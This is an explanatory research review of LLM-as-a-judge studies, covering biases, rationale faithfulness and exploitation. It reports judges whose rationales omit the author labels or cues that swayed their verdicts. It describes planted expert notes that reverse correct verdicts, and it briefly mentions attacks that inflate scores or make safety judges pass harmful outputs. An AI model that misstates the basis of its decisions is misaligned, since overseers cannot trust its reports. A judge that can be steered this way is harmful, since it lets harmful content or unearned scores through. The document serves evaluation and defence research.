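# Do LLM judges' explanations match the criteria they use, and can the judges be exploited?

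## What an LLM judge does and what a faithful explanation of it would be

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades texts. Developers mostly use judges to grade other language models' answers, which human raters used to do. They switched in large part because judges cost less. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran five language models from 2026 as judges and paid $0.31 to $7.28 per thousand comparisons, depending on the model.

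Judges usually write a reason for each verdict, called a rationale. A developer who reads "answer 1 is more accurate" will assume that accuracy decided the comparison. It may have, or something else may have decided it and the rationale merely fits the verdict. Telling these two cases apart requires some definitions.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function, R = P_θ(X_n, C), where X_n is the n texts being assessed, C is the rest of the prompt (instructions, criteria and sometimes worked examples), θ is the model's parameters and R is the result. When n = 1, the judge scores a single answer, for example from 1 to 10. When n = 2, it makes a pairwise comparison and picks the better answer, and when n is larger, it ranks the answers. The parameters stay fixed during judging, so the developer steers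 the judge by changing C.

The most important part of C is usually the rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to apply, sometimes with weights. Lukassen and colleagues used the prompt from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases by Ye and colleagues (2025). The prompt lists six criteria for comparing the answers, including helpfulness and accuracy, and tells the judge to ignore the answers' order, their length and the names of the assistants. The judge replies with a short explanation that ends in a verdict, which a script extracts. Careful developers run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

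A judge can give its rationale before or after its verdict, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes what each depends on in the two cases. If the verdict comes first, the model produces it from the prompt alone and then writes the rationale from the prompt and the verdict, so the rationale cannot have influenced the verdict. If the rationale comes first, the model writes it from the prompt and then produces the verdict from both. The rationale can then influence the verdict, but so can a feature of the prompt that the rationale never mentions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reports that several studies found step-by-step reasoning brings judges' scores closer to human ones. None of those studies tested whether the reasoning matched what drove the scores.

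Some judges give no reasons. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer.

LLM judges measure performance, help to improve models and produce data, according to a classification that Chehbouni and colleagues take from an earlier survey. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use judges to compare models. The results of such comparisons are often summarized as a win rate, the share that an answer or model wins, with each tie counted as half a win. In training, a judge supplies the preferences or feedback from which another model learns. A reward model is closely related to a judge and has learned from preferences to give an answer a numerical score. Companies also use judges as guardrails that screen prompts and outputs for harmful content. If a judge applies an unintended criterion, it distorts a benchmark's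 ranking, and in training the next model learns to satisfy that criterion.

The usual check on a judge is its agreement with human raters. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairwise comparisons with expert verdicts. Raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, ranged from only 0.38 to 0.51. Even perfect agreement would not show which criteria a judge uses, because it could reach the experts' verdicts by relying on some feature that happens to accompany quality in the test set.

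### Stated criteria, used criteria and the known biases

A judge's stated criteria are the standards in its rubric or rationale. Its used criteria are the features of the input that change the verdict when someone changes them. The rubric and the rationale may conflict, and the used criteria may differ from both.

Finding out which criteria a judge uses takes an experiment that changes one feature, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the verdict changes. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt is identical (Claude Haiku 5.5 did so about 9 times in 100 on one of Lukassen and colleagues' two datasets), so a feature counts as having an effect only if changing it changes verdicts more often than that. It is also hard to change one feature alone. Rewriting an answer in an angry tone also makes it less clear, so Lukassen and colleagues cannot say how much of the effect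 they found for emotional tone is due to tone.

Much of the literature on LLM judges documents criteria that judges use but nobody would put in a rubric. The best known is position bias, the tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt, which has shrunk in recent judges. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the 2026 language models, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. Norman and colleagues found that the bias varied widely among their 21 judges. The share of wins for the first-placed answer differed from one half by as little as 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and as much as 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

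The evidence on length is less consistent. Older judges favoured long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge), though they used a single rubric and switched off the models' built-in reasoning. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that handle images as well as text were more sensitive to length than to position. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer with empty text, all five 2026 language models switched away from it more often than chance would explain. A correlation near zero may therefore result from two reactions that cancel out, one to added substance and one to added filler.

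Self-preference, the third classic bias, is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026). *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges gave higher average scores to their own answers, while *Judging the Judges* found that judges did not always prefer answers from their own model family. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may be better than the others.

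CALM adds a longer list of biases, several of which involve a cue, meaning information unrelated to the quality of an answer. In its example question, which asks whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger, the wrong answer, 3.11, could come with an invented citation (authority bias), a claim that 90% of people prefer it (bandwagon bias), the name of a famous model as its author ("compassion fade"), an irrelevant remark (distraction), an emotional tone (sentiment) or a note on the author's identity (diversity). A judge with "fallacy oversight" ignores broken reasoning if the result is right. No 2026 language model still reached Lukassen and colleagues' threshold for bias, 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, in response to majority claims or famous names. Reactions to tone and citations had not weakened since 2024. Surprisingly, an invented citation on the better answer now tends to count against that answer,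 which might be sound judgment because the citation is fake.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

An explanation of a judge is faithful if it names the used criteria with roughly their real importance. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that it can be so whether or not the model was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Fidelity applies to explanations that can make predictions of their own, such as a rule or a formula that imitates the judge. It is the share of cases in which the imitation M′ reaches the same verdict as the judge M:

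fidelity = (number of inputs x with M′(x) = M(x)) / (number of inputs)

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes these distinctions for language technology in general and gives an example of an explanation that is convincing without being faithful. A system marks the words in a text that supposedly drove its output, but the marks fall on random content words when the output is correct and on random punctuation when it is wrong. Users quickly learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking marks and make better decisions as a result, although the marks have nothing to do with how the system works.

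An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. Suppose a judge picks the better answer unless the two are nearly equal in quality, in which case it picks the first. If its rationale for one of those close calls is "chosen because it came first", the rationale is accurate, but most readers would reject it as a reason. It also has low fidelity as a general rule. If one comparison in ten is that close and the order is random, "take the first answer" matches the judge's choice in 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of cases, only slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

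High fidelity alone does little to show that an explanation is faithful. If the more accurate answers in a test set also tend to contain more commas, the rule "take the answer with more commas" might match the verdicts of a judge that favors accuracy in 90 comparisons out of 100. The rule would still be unpersuasive as an explanation, and it would be unfaithful because deleting the commas would not change the verdicts.

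Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people's ratings of an explanation can only measure its plausibility, not its faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation leaves something out and anyone who searches long enough will find an input on which it fails.

### An example judge

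Consider a judge whose rationales always state that it rewards accuracy only. Its choices, however, fit this formula, with both properties on a scale from 0 to 10:

score = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × confident tone

| | Accuracy | Confident tone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 9 | 4.2 + 2.7 = 6.9 |
| Answer 2 | 7 | 5 | 4.9 + 1.5 = 6.4 |

The judge picks answer 1 and calls it more accurate, but answer 2 scores one point higher on accuracy, which is worth 0.7 in the total. Answer 1 wins because it scores four points higher on tone, which is worth 1.2. We can confirm that the judge uses tone by rewriting answer 1 to sound less confident, lowering its tone score to 7 but keeping its content the same. Its total then drops to 6.3, and the judge picks answer 2.

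In this pair, the rationale makes two separate errors: it misdescribes the answers, and it misdescribes how the judge chose between them. If answer 1 had an accuracy of 8, the judge would still pick it, now by 1.9 points, and "more accurate" would be true of the answer. But it would still explain the verdict poorly, because tone supplies 1.2 of those 1.9 points. Checking a rationale against the answers therefore cannot show that it is faithful.

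The rule "the more accurate answer wins" could still have high fidelity. It fails only when the less accurate answer's lead on tone is more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times its deficit in accuracy. In a test set with few such pairs, the stated criterion would predict nearly every verdict, and a developer might never notice the 0.3 weight on tone.

The weights are invented, but the tendency they illustrate is plausible. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for a confident, authoritative tone, even when the content is wrong, among the documented biases of judges, but gives no estimate of its size.

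### Explanations from the judge and explanations of the judge

A rationale is a self-explanation, since the same model produces both the verdict and the rationale. Researchers can also explain a judge's verdicts without relying on its rationales, by collecting many verdicts and working out which properties of the answers account for them. With enough comparisons, they could recover the 0.7 and the 0.3 above from the verdicts alone, provided they thought to include tone as a property and the answers' tone and accuracy did not always go together.

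Explanations also differ in scope. A rationale covers one verdict, but a developer who wants to predict how the judge will treat future answers needs an account of its policy, meaning the pattern behind all its verdicts. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) builds such an account from explanations of single verdicts. In one example, a guardrail judge labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The method explains this verdict using concepts, which are properties that people can name. It gives "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery" as reasons for the label, and "culinary context" as a reason against it. It then merges many such explanations into a short set of rules for the judge as a whole.

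For two judges and seven datasets, the rules matched between 57% and 98% of the verdicts. Gajcin et al. also asked 18 colleagues to predict verdicts. Those who had the rules got 60% right, compared with 58% for those who had a simpler word-based explanation and 50% expected from guessing between the two possible verdicts. The study is small, but it suggests that even a rule set that imitates a judge well may do little to help readers understand the judge.

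Doubts about self-explanations come from research on language models in general. Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues in questions, such as hints about an answer's position or the opinion a user would like to hear, and checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the cue when it had changed the answer. Sun summarises this and related work as showing that reasoning can be coherent and convincing yet justify an answer after the fact, without mentioning what influenced it. A 2026 study by Zaman and Srivastava, which Sun also cites, qualifies the finding, since a cue may go unmentioned because the model had too little room to write everything down. The rationale is still incomplete for anyone relying on it, but in that case a longer one might fix the problem. Extra length would not help if the reasoning only justifies the answer after the fact.

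Sun and her co-workers trained models to do better on one measure of faithful reasoning, but the models did not consistently improve on other measures. In an experimental result, "faithful" therefore means faithful by a particular test.

### Exploitation

Exploiting a judge means raising the score it gives an answer without an equal gain in the answer's quality, as measured independently of the judge. The independent measure might be an answer key, a panel of experts or, for code, a set of tests. In the example, rewriting answer 2 in the tone of answer 1 raises its score from 6.4 to 7.6 but leaves its accuracy at 7. This is exploitation if the independent measure counts only accuracy.

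Whether people can exploit a judge is separate from whether its explanations are faithful. If a judge has the same weights as before, 70% for accuracy and 30% for confident tone, and its rationales state them, its explanations are faithful. It is still easy to exploit, because anyone can make an answer sound more confident. A different judge might grade arithmetic problems only by comparing the final number with an answer key, while its rationales cite clear structure. Those rationales misstate the criteria it uses, but the only way to get a higher score is to get the number right.

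The two questions are related in practice because a faithful explanation shows a judge's owner what to repair and shows everyone else what to exploit. But an attacker doesn't need such an explanation. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work by Raina and colleagues on universal attacks that inflate judges' scores, and work by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless.

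## Judges that are swayed by author labels and do not say so

Turpin and colleagues tested language models by planting cues and checking whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to judges, using invented labels for who wrote each answer or when it was written. In some of their tests, swapping the labels changed more than a third of a judge's choices, yet none of its rationales mentioned the labels.

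### The experiment

The researchers took 100 pairs of texts from each of two datasets, ELI5 and LitBench. ELI5 comes from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people answer factual questions in simple language. The two answers in each pair respond to the same question and have similar lengths. LitBench contains creative writing, and the texts in each pair were written for the same prompt. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B.

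Each judge read the question and both answers, then a one-sentence label for each answer, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" for the first and a similar sentence dating the second to 1950. The judge gave the number of the better answer and briefly explained why it was better. It then judged the same answers in the same order with the labels swapped. Only the labels changed, so if a judge consistently sides with one label, the label must be the cause.

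The labels were all made up. Besides the date, they described the source of an answer (a human, an LLM, an unknown source or, in one test, a human expert) or its author's age (old or young), gender, ethnicity (Black or White) or education (educated or uneducated).

The prompt template puts the verdict before the explanation, so if a judge kept to this order, its explanation cannot have influenced its choice.

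### How the study counts shifts and mentions

The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label. For example, a rationale that prefers "the newer response" because its information is more current would count. The paper does not explain how the researchers identified these mentions, so it is unclear whether they counted vaguer wording, such as praise for an "up to date" answer.

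The verdict shift rate is harder to pin down because the paper defines it in two ways. According to the text, it is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes when the labels swap places. According to the table captions, it is the difference between how often the judge picks the first answer under one arrangement of the labels and how often it does so under the other. These are different quantities. Suppose a judge sees ten pairs. In four of them it picks whichever answer has the "new" label, in one it picks whichever has the "old" label, and in five it sticks with the same answer throughout. With *a* pairs that follow "new", *b* that follow "old" and *n* pairs in total, the two definitions give:

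share of changed verdicts = (a + b) / n = (4 + 1) / 10 = 50%

net difference = (a − b) / n = (4 − 1) / 10 = 30%

The tables must be reporting the net difference, not the share of verdicts that changed, because some of their values for gender and ethnicity are negative. The number of changed verdicts may be much higher. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier and smaller version of the study, gives the underlying rates for GPT-4o on ELI5. GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the "new" label, and in 42 when it had the "old" one. The net shift is 30 points, but between 30 and 86 verdicts could have changed. The total would be 30 if every change followed the "new" label, and 86 if 58 changes followed it and 28 went the other way.

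An advantage of a net figure is that random changes in verdicts tend to cancel out, whereas a count of all changed verdicts would include them. But real effects can also cancel out. If a judge favoured the "male" answer in 20 pairs and the "female" answer in 20 others, its net shift would be zero.

### Date labels

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on LitBench. Swapping the dates moved its choices by 71 points towards the "new" text, and its rationales never mentioned the dates on either dataset. The other five judges shifted less, though most of them still shifted a lot:

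| Judge | ELI5: shift towards "new" (points) | ELI5: rationales mentioning the date | LitBench: shift towards "new" (points) | LitBench: rationales mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

It is debatable whether a judge should ignore the date of a factual answer. An explanation of genetics from 1950 would probably be out of date, and a judge that cannot check every claim might sensibly take that into account. Whether it should do so affects whether we call the judge biased, but either way, a faithful rationale would mention the date if it helped decide the verdict.

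Gemma's shift was almost as large on LitBench as on ELI5 (31 points against 37), but the share of its rationales that mentioned the date fell from 46% on ELI5 to zero on LitBench. So how often a judge mentions a label is a poor guide to how much the label affects it. Gemma may mention the date when it would seem a legitimate reason, as it might for a factual answer but hardly for a story. The results for ethnicity do not fit this explanation well, though.

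Marioriyad and colleagues also conclude that labels influence judgments of creative writing more, with an average shift of 23 points on LitBench and 18 on ELI5. A plain average of their tables gives only about 19 and 15. With date labels, all five judges in the table shifted less on LitBench than on ELI5, contrary to the conclusion. The education labels support it better, with average shifts of 41 points on LitBench and 31 on ELI5.

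### Source, education, age, gender and ethnicity

The judges preferred answers labelled as human to answers labelled as the work of an LLM, but no judge mentioned the source in more than 2% of its rationales. The shifts were often small. GPT-4o shifted by 6 points on ELI5 and 16 on LitBench. On ELI5, it shifted by 18 points when the labels were "human expert" and "unknown", compared with 7 when they were "human" and "unknown". Only *The Silent Judge* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shifted by 22 points towards "human" stories over "LLM" ones on LitBench and never mentioned the source.

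For the other four families, the six judges' results fell into these ranges. Positive shifts favour the educated, old, male and Black labels.

| Label | ELI5: shift (points) | ELI5: mentions | LitBench: shift (points) | LitBench: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 14 to 51 | 2.5% to 76% | 8 to 74 | 1.5% to 13% |
| Age | 7 to 21 | 0% to 8% | 7 to 31 | 0% |
| Gender | −5 to 4 | 0% | −6 to 2 | 0% |
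| Ethnicity | −3 to 5 | 0% to 46% | 0 to 8 | 0% to 4% |

Education had the largest effect of any label. Qwen3 235B shifted by 74 points towards the "educated" author on LitBench and mentioned education in 13% of its rationales. On ELI5 it shifted by 51 points and mentioned education in 76%. Gemma shifted by 36 points on ELI5 and mentioned education in 58% of its rationales, while the remaining judges mentioned it in 7% or fewer. Gemma and Qwen account for most of the mentions. The paper reports that open-weight models sometimes name the label and closed ones almost never do, but Llama, which is also open-weight, usually named it about as rarely as the closed models.

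Ethnicity is the odd case because Qwen mentioned it in 46% of its ELI5 rationales and Gemma in 25%, yet their net shifts were −3 and 0 points. The small shifts for gender and ethnicity do not support the paper's claim that the judges are effectively neutral, because opposite effects may have cancelled out and 100 pairs are too few to detect a small bias. On LitBench, five of the six judges leaned slightly towards the "Black" label and none towards the "White" one. Leanings of this size can be real. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that several language models favoured applicants with Black-sounding names by about 3 to 5 points when deciding whom to interview for a job. Its dataset had 1,336 applications, enough to tell such an effect from chance.

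### What an unmentioned label proves

A rationale need not mention a label that did not affect the verdict. The acknowledgment rate covers all rationales, including these, so a rate of 0% can mean very different things depending on how much the labels shifted the verdicts.

When a judge picks the "new" answer under both arrangements, each of its two verdicts would have been different had the labels been the other way round. Both rationales should then mention the date. If the net shift is *S* and the acknowledgment rate is *A*, at least *S* per cent of all rationales belong to verdicts of this kind and at most *A* per cent mention the label, which gives a minimum for the rationales that leave out a label on which the verdict depended:

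omissions ≥ S − A

The minimum is 30% of all rationales for GPT-4o with the date labels on ELI5, 71% for Claude 3 Haiku with the dates on LitBench, and 61% for Qwen with the education labels on LitBench. It is only 6% for GPT-4o when choosing between "human" and "LLM" answers on ELI5, and the other 94% of rationales may have been right not to mention the source. For Gemma with the dates on ELI5, *S* − *A* is negative (37 − 46), so the figures do not prove any omissions. Gemma may have mentioned the date in every case where it affected the verdict, or only in cases where it did not.

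A shift of 6 points in 100 pairs could be chance, and the paper reports no significance tests. The usual test for paired data, McNemar's, uses only the pairs whose verdict changed and calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if both directions were equally likely. If six verdicts changed, all in the same direction, the probability is about 3%. If seven changed in one direction and one in the other, which also gives a net shift of 6, it is 7%, above the conventional threshold of 5%. GPT-4o's shift of 30 points is unlikely to be chance, since even the least favourable split, 58 to 28, has a probability of about 0.2%.

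Arcuschin and colleagues have a better way to measure how often judges fail to mention an attribute that influenced them. They changed one attribute of a job, loan or university application at a time and checked for mentions only in pairs where the decision changed, because the other pairs would dilute the result. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but only 12.4% of responses in the pairs with a changed decision cited religion. In one such pair, the applicant's finances were identical, yet one response described the debts as an insurmountable problem and the other described them as outweighed by a good credit record. Marioriyad and colleagues could calculate the same rate from their existing data, which would show whether Gemma mentions the date in the cases where it changes the decision.

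A rationale that mentions the label does not prove that the label caused the verdict. Qwen often refers to ethnicity but shows hardly any net shift, which suggests that some judges simply repeat information from the prompt. A rationale can also bring up a label in order to dismiss it. Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal as a mention, because the reader at least learns that the model considered the attribute, but they do not count simple repetition.

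A more fundamental objection is that a rationale may omit a cue only because it has limited space. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested this on language models' step-by-step reasoning. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and found that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. When they generated 16 responses per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to almost 90% for one small model, Gemma 3 4B. But extra responses made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

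This defence only partly excuses the judges. If every response has the same chance of mentioning the hint, a 13% chance is enough for at least one of 16 responses to mention it 90% of the time, but a developer normally reads one rationale per verdict. Zaman and Srivastava also argue that reasoning can pass a hint's influence on to the answer without naming the hint, but a rationale that comes after the verdict cannot have helped produce it. Brevity can excuse leaving out a minor factor, but it is a weak excuse for leaving out one that can reverse 30 or 70 verdicts in 100, especially as the rationales in *The Silent Judge* did mention clarity, fluency and completeness.

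The wording of the prompt is a better excuse for not mentioning the labels. It asked why the chosen answer was better and told the judge to consider correctness and clarity. "It was written in 2025" does not answer that question well, even if the date caused the verdict. Judges might have mentioned the labels more often if the prompt had asked what influenced their choice. But most developers ask for reasons in much the same way as Marioriyad and colleagues did, and they would be wrong to read the replies as a full list of the criteria used. The lack of mentions also does not show whether the labels changed how the judges described the answers, which is the subject of *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026).

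### Judges of 2026

Newer models have replaced all six judges in the study. Several studies have measured how much author labels shift newer judges' verdicts, but nobody seems to have measured both that shift and whether the rationales mention the labels in judges from 2026.

The closest study is *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, from August 2026. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked 20 ideas for a story from a list of 200. They then rated selections of this kind from 1 to 7, with a label attributing each selection to either the judge itself or "another language model". The same selections scored 0.43 points higher on average with the judge's own label, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges scored selections higher with their own label, but the size and direction of the shift from unlabelled ratings varied.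 Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own and left the others about the same, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for selections labelled as another model's. In a test with research proposals, the judge's own label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1. The judges wrote short justifications, but the analysis concerns their scores.

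Such shifts are consistent with the finding by Lukassen and colleagues that famous model names no longer sway 2026 judges much. A half-point change in a rating would leave many pairwise choices unchanged, because one answer is often better by more than that. Lukassen and colleagues also told their judges to ignore the assistants' names, whereas Marioriyad and colleagues gave no instruction about the labels. Marioriyad and colleagues included a control that the older study lacks. Besides notes about an author's gender or ethnicity, they tested a neutral one, "software engineer", to find out how much of the effect comes from adding any note at all.

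Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested a stronger cue on judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another AI system completed a task. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 235B, a model that Marioriyad and colleagues had also tested. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the judge's original verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and dataset. A simple instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut the rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%, although the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of cue the judge would see.

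Sonnet 4.6 responded mainly to the claim in a note, rather than to the person it was attributed to. Notes attributed to an expert had the largest effect, but a note that named a source without making a claim had about as much effect as a meaningless note of the same length. This suggests that a label alone is a much weaker cue than a stated verdict. However, the notes named a reviewer as the source, not the author of the work, so the result does not settle how Sonnet would react to the author labels that swayed GPT-4o.

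The tool-using judges also left more evidence that the note had changed their verdicts. For each correct verdict that the note overturned, a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compared the judge's work with and without the note. In 67% of these cases for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7, the panel found that the judge had investigated properly and stated the right conclusion, then reversed it to agree with the note. Someone who read the whole record could notice this contradiction, but a developer who received only a verdict and a brief reason, as in the experiments with author labels, could not.

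## Explanations that change when only the labels change

Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges rarely mention the author labels that sway them, but a label could also affect an explanation without appearing in it. A judge might praise a summary's fluency if it believes a language model wrote it, and call the same summary vague if it believes an older program did. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) tested for such changes by showing five judges the same pairs of summaries with different labels and measuring how much the verdicts and explanations changed. The verdicts changed a lot, but the evidence that the labels affected the explanations is weaker, mainly because the study does not measure how much the explanations would have changed with the same labels.

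### Near-identical summaries with different labels

The researchers built a dataset of 1,000 summaries because the judges had probably seen the standard test sets during training. The source documents cover business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. Language models wrote some summaries, and four older programs (TextRank, LexRank, KL-Sum and SumBasic) produced the others by extracting sentences from the documents.

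For most experiments, the researchers had one language model write two paraphrases with the same content. Two people each checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. Comparing a language model's summary with another program's would have been a poor test of labels. Each judge picked the language model's summary in at least 970 of 1,000 comparisons, whichever program wrote the other one, probably because it was better.

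The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

- no labels;
- "true" labels, with summary 1 marked as the work of a language model and summary 2 as the work of an older program;
- the same labels inverted;
- a badge that looks credible but carries no information (the paper does not give its wording);
- inverted labels that the researchers corrected after the judge had given its verdict.

Half of the "true" labels are false for these pairs because a language model wrote both summaries. The test is still valid because it only requires that the labels be unrelated to quality.

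The judges were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B, all small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. They ran at temperature 0, so they always picked the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). With the direct prompt, they had to give a verdict, which could be a tie, and then explain it in two to four sentences.

### Cue invariance

A judge is cue-invariant if its verdicts and explanations stay the same when only the cues change. Let X be the document and the two summaries, C the labels, r the verdict and e the explanation. The symbol φ stands for any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a label. The paper requires two things:

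Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Adding labels leaves the probability of each verdict unchanged under the first equation and the average value of the property unchanged under the second.

The researchers chose this indirect standard because nobody can control every feature of a text that a judge might rely on. They also define faithfulness directly as Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X), which means that once we know the texts, the explanation does not change the probability of the verdict. But if a judge always gives the same verdict on the same texts, no explanation can change that probability, so even a nonsensical one would count as faithful.

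Cue invariance avoids that problem, but it is more a standard for good judging than for faithful explanation. Suppose a judge picks summary 1 because of its label and writes, "I chose this one because a language model wrote it." The judge violates both equations, but its explanation is faithful. The paper calls cue invariance a necessary condition for reliable explanations, which is true only if "reliable" also means that the judge used acceptable criteria.

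### How the labels moved the verdicts

The researchers assume that the language-model label favours the summary that carries it. They first measure how far verdicts move towards that summary:

label-directed shift = max(0, share with labels − share without labels)

Mistral picked summary 1 in 55% of comparisons without labels and in 100% with true labels, a shift of 0.45. They then divide this by all the movement into any outcome:

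label anchoring = label-directed shift / (shift to favoured summary + shift to other summary + shift to ties)

A label anchoring value of 1 means that all the movement, however small, was in the direction the label favored. The judges never declared a tie with the direct prompt in the main experiments, so any gain for one summary was an equal loss for the other, and label anchoring could only be 0 or 1. The paper reports 1.00 for all five judges with true labels, but a judge that changed only one verdict in 1,000 toward the label would also have scored 1.00.

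The raw counts are more informative. This table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge picked summary 1 with the direct prompt:

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Inverted labels | Badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

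Adding true labels moved between 29 and 49 verdicts in 100 towards summary 1, which was labelled as a language model's work. If this shift came from a preference for such work, inverting the labels should have sent the judges to summary 2, but none switched. Gemma's preference for summary 1 fell by 20 points and Llama's by 10, while the other three judges did not react. Marioriyad and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the two arrangements of the labels, which gives only those 20 and 10 points. The rest of the movement seems to come from the presence of labels, whatever they say.

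The paper is inconsistent about which summary the inverted labels favour, so even this reading is uncertain. In its definitions, summary 2 is favoured, but in parts of its appendix, summary 1 is. If the language-model label stayed with summary 1, the condition can't separate the label's effect from a preference for summary 1. In another appendix table, the direct prompt moves 21 to 25 verdicts in 100 towards summary 2 under inverted labels, whereas in the counts above, 26 to 49 move towards summary 1. The researchers also report randomizing the order of the summaries, which makes a constant preference for summary 1 even harder to explain.

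In a further check, the judges compared two copies of the same summary with different labels. They declared a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases. The labels evidently had little effect when the texts were identical, though that may be because the judges noticed the texts were the same.

The largest changes came when the researchers told the judges that the labels had been the wrong way round. The judges then changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, which the paper attributes to the labels. But Mistral and Zephyr had picked summary 1 every time under both true and inverted labels, so the correction gave them no reason to change their verdicts. They still changed 76% and 82% of them. The correction may have acted as a hint that their answers were wrong. *Jagged Judges* (2026) pressed nine judges to reconsider and found that none was consistently good at either holding firm or correcting its mistakes.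 Asking the judges to compare the pair again, without any new information about the labels, would have shown how many of the changes came from being asked again.

### How much of the change in wording is due to the labels

To study explanations separately from verdicts, the researchers compared only the cases where a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Explanation drift rescales this to run from 0 to 1:

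drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Two explanations with a similarity of 0.70, for example, have a drift of (1 − 0.70) / 2 = 0.15.

The paper reports a drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 across all judges and labels and concludes that the judges rewrote their explanations substantially. These values are hard to believe. A drift of 0.78 implies a similarity of 1 − 2 × 0.78 = −0.56 between two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, but embeddings of texts on the same topic normally have a clearly positive similarity. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered one of the summaries, and the drift with the direct prompt was only 0.13 to 0.18. It would be odd if a new label changed explanations five times as much as a new text did. The paper may have mislabeled its change rate, the share of explanations whose drift exceeds some threshold, as drift.

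The drift needs to be compared with a baseline, whatever its correct values are. It was similar for true labels, inverted labels and the meaningless badge, which suggests that it does not depend on what the label means. Any edit to a prompt can change a close choice between two words early in an explanation, and everything after that word may then change too. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should compare a targeted change with harmless paraphrases of the prompt, because comparing it with an unchanged prompt overstates its effect. Brown and colleagues used a meaningless note of the same length as a similar control. Tapwal and colleagues could have used the badge this way, but they count its effect as further evidence of bias.

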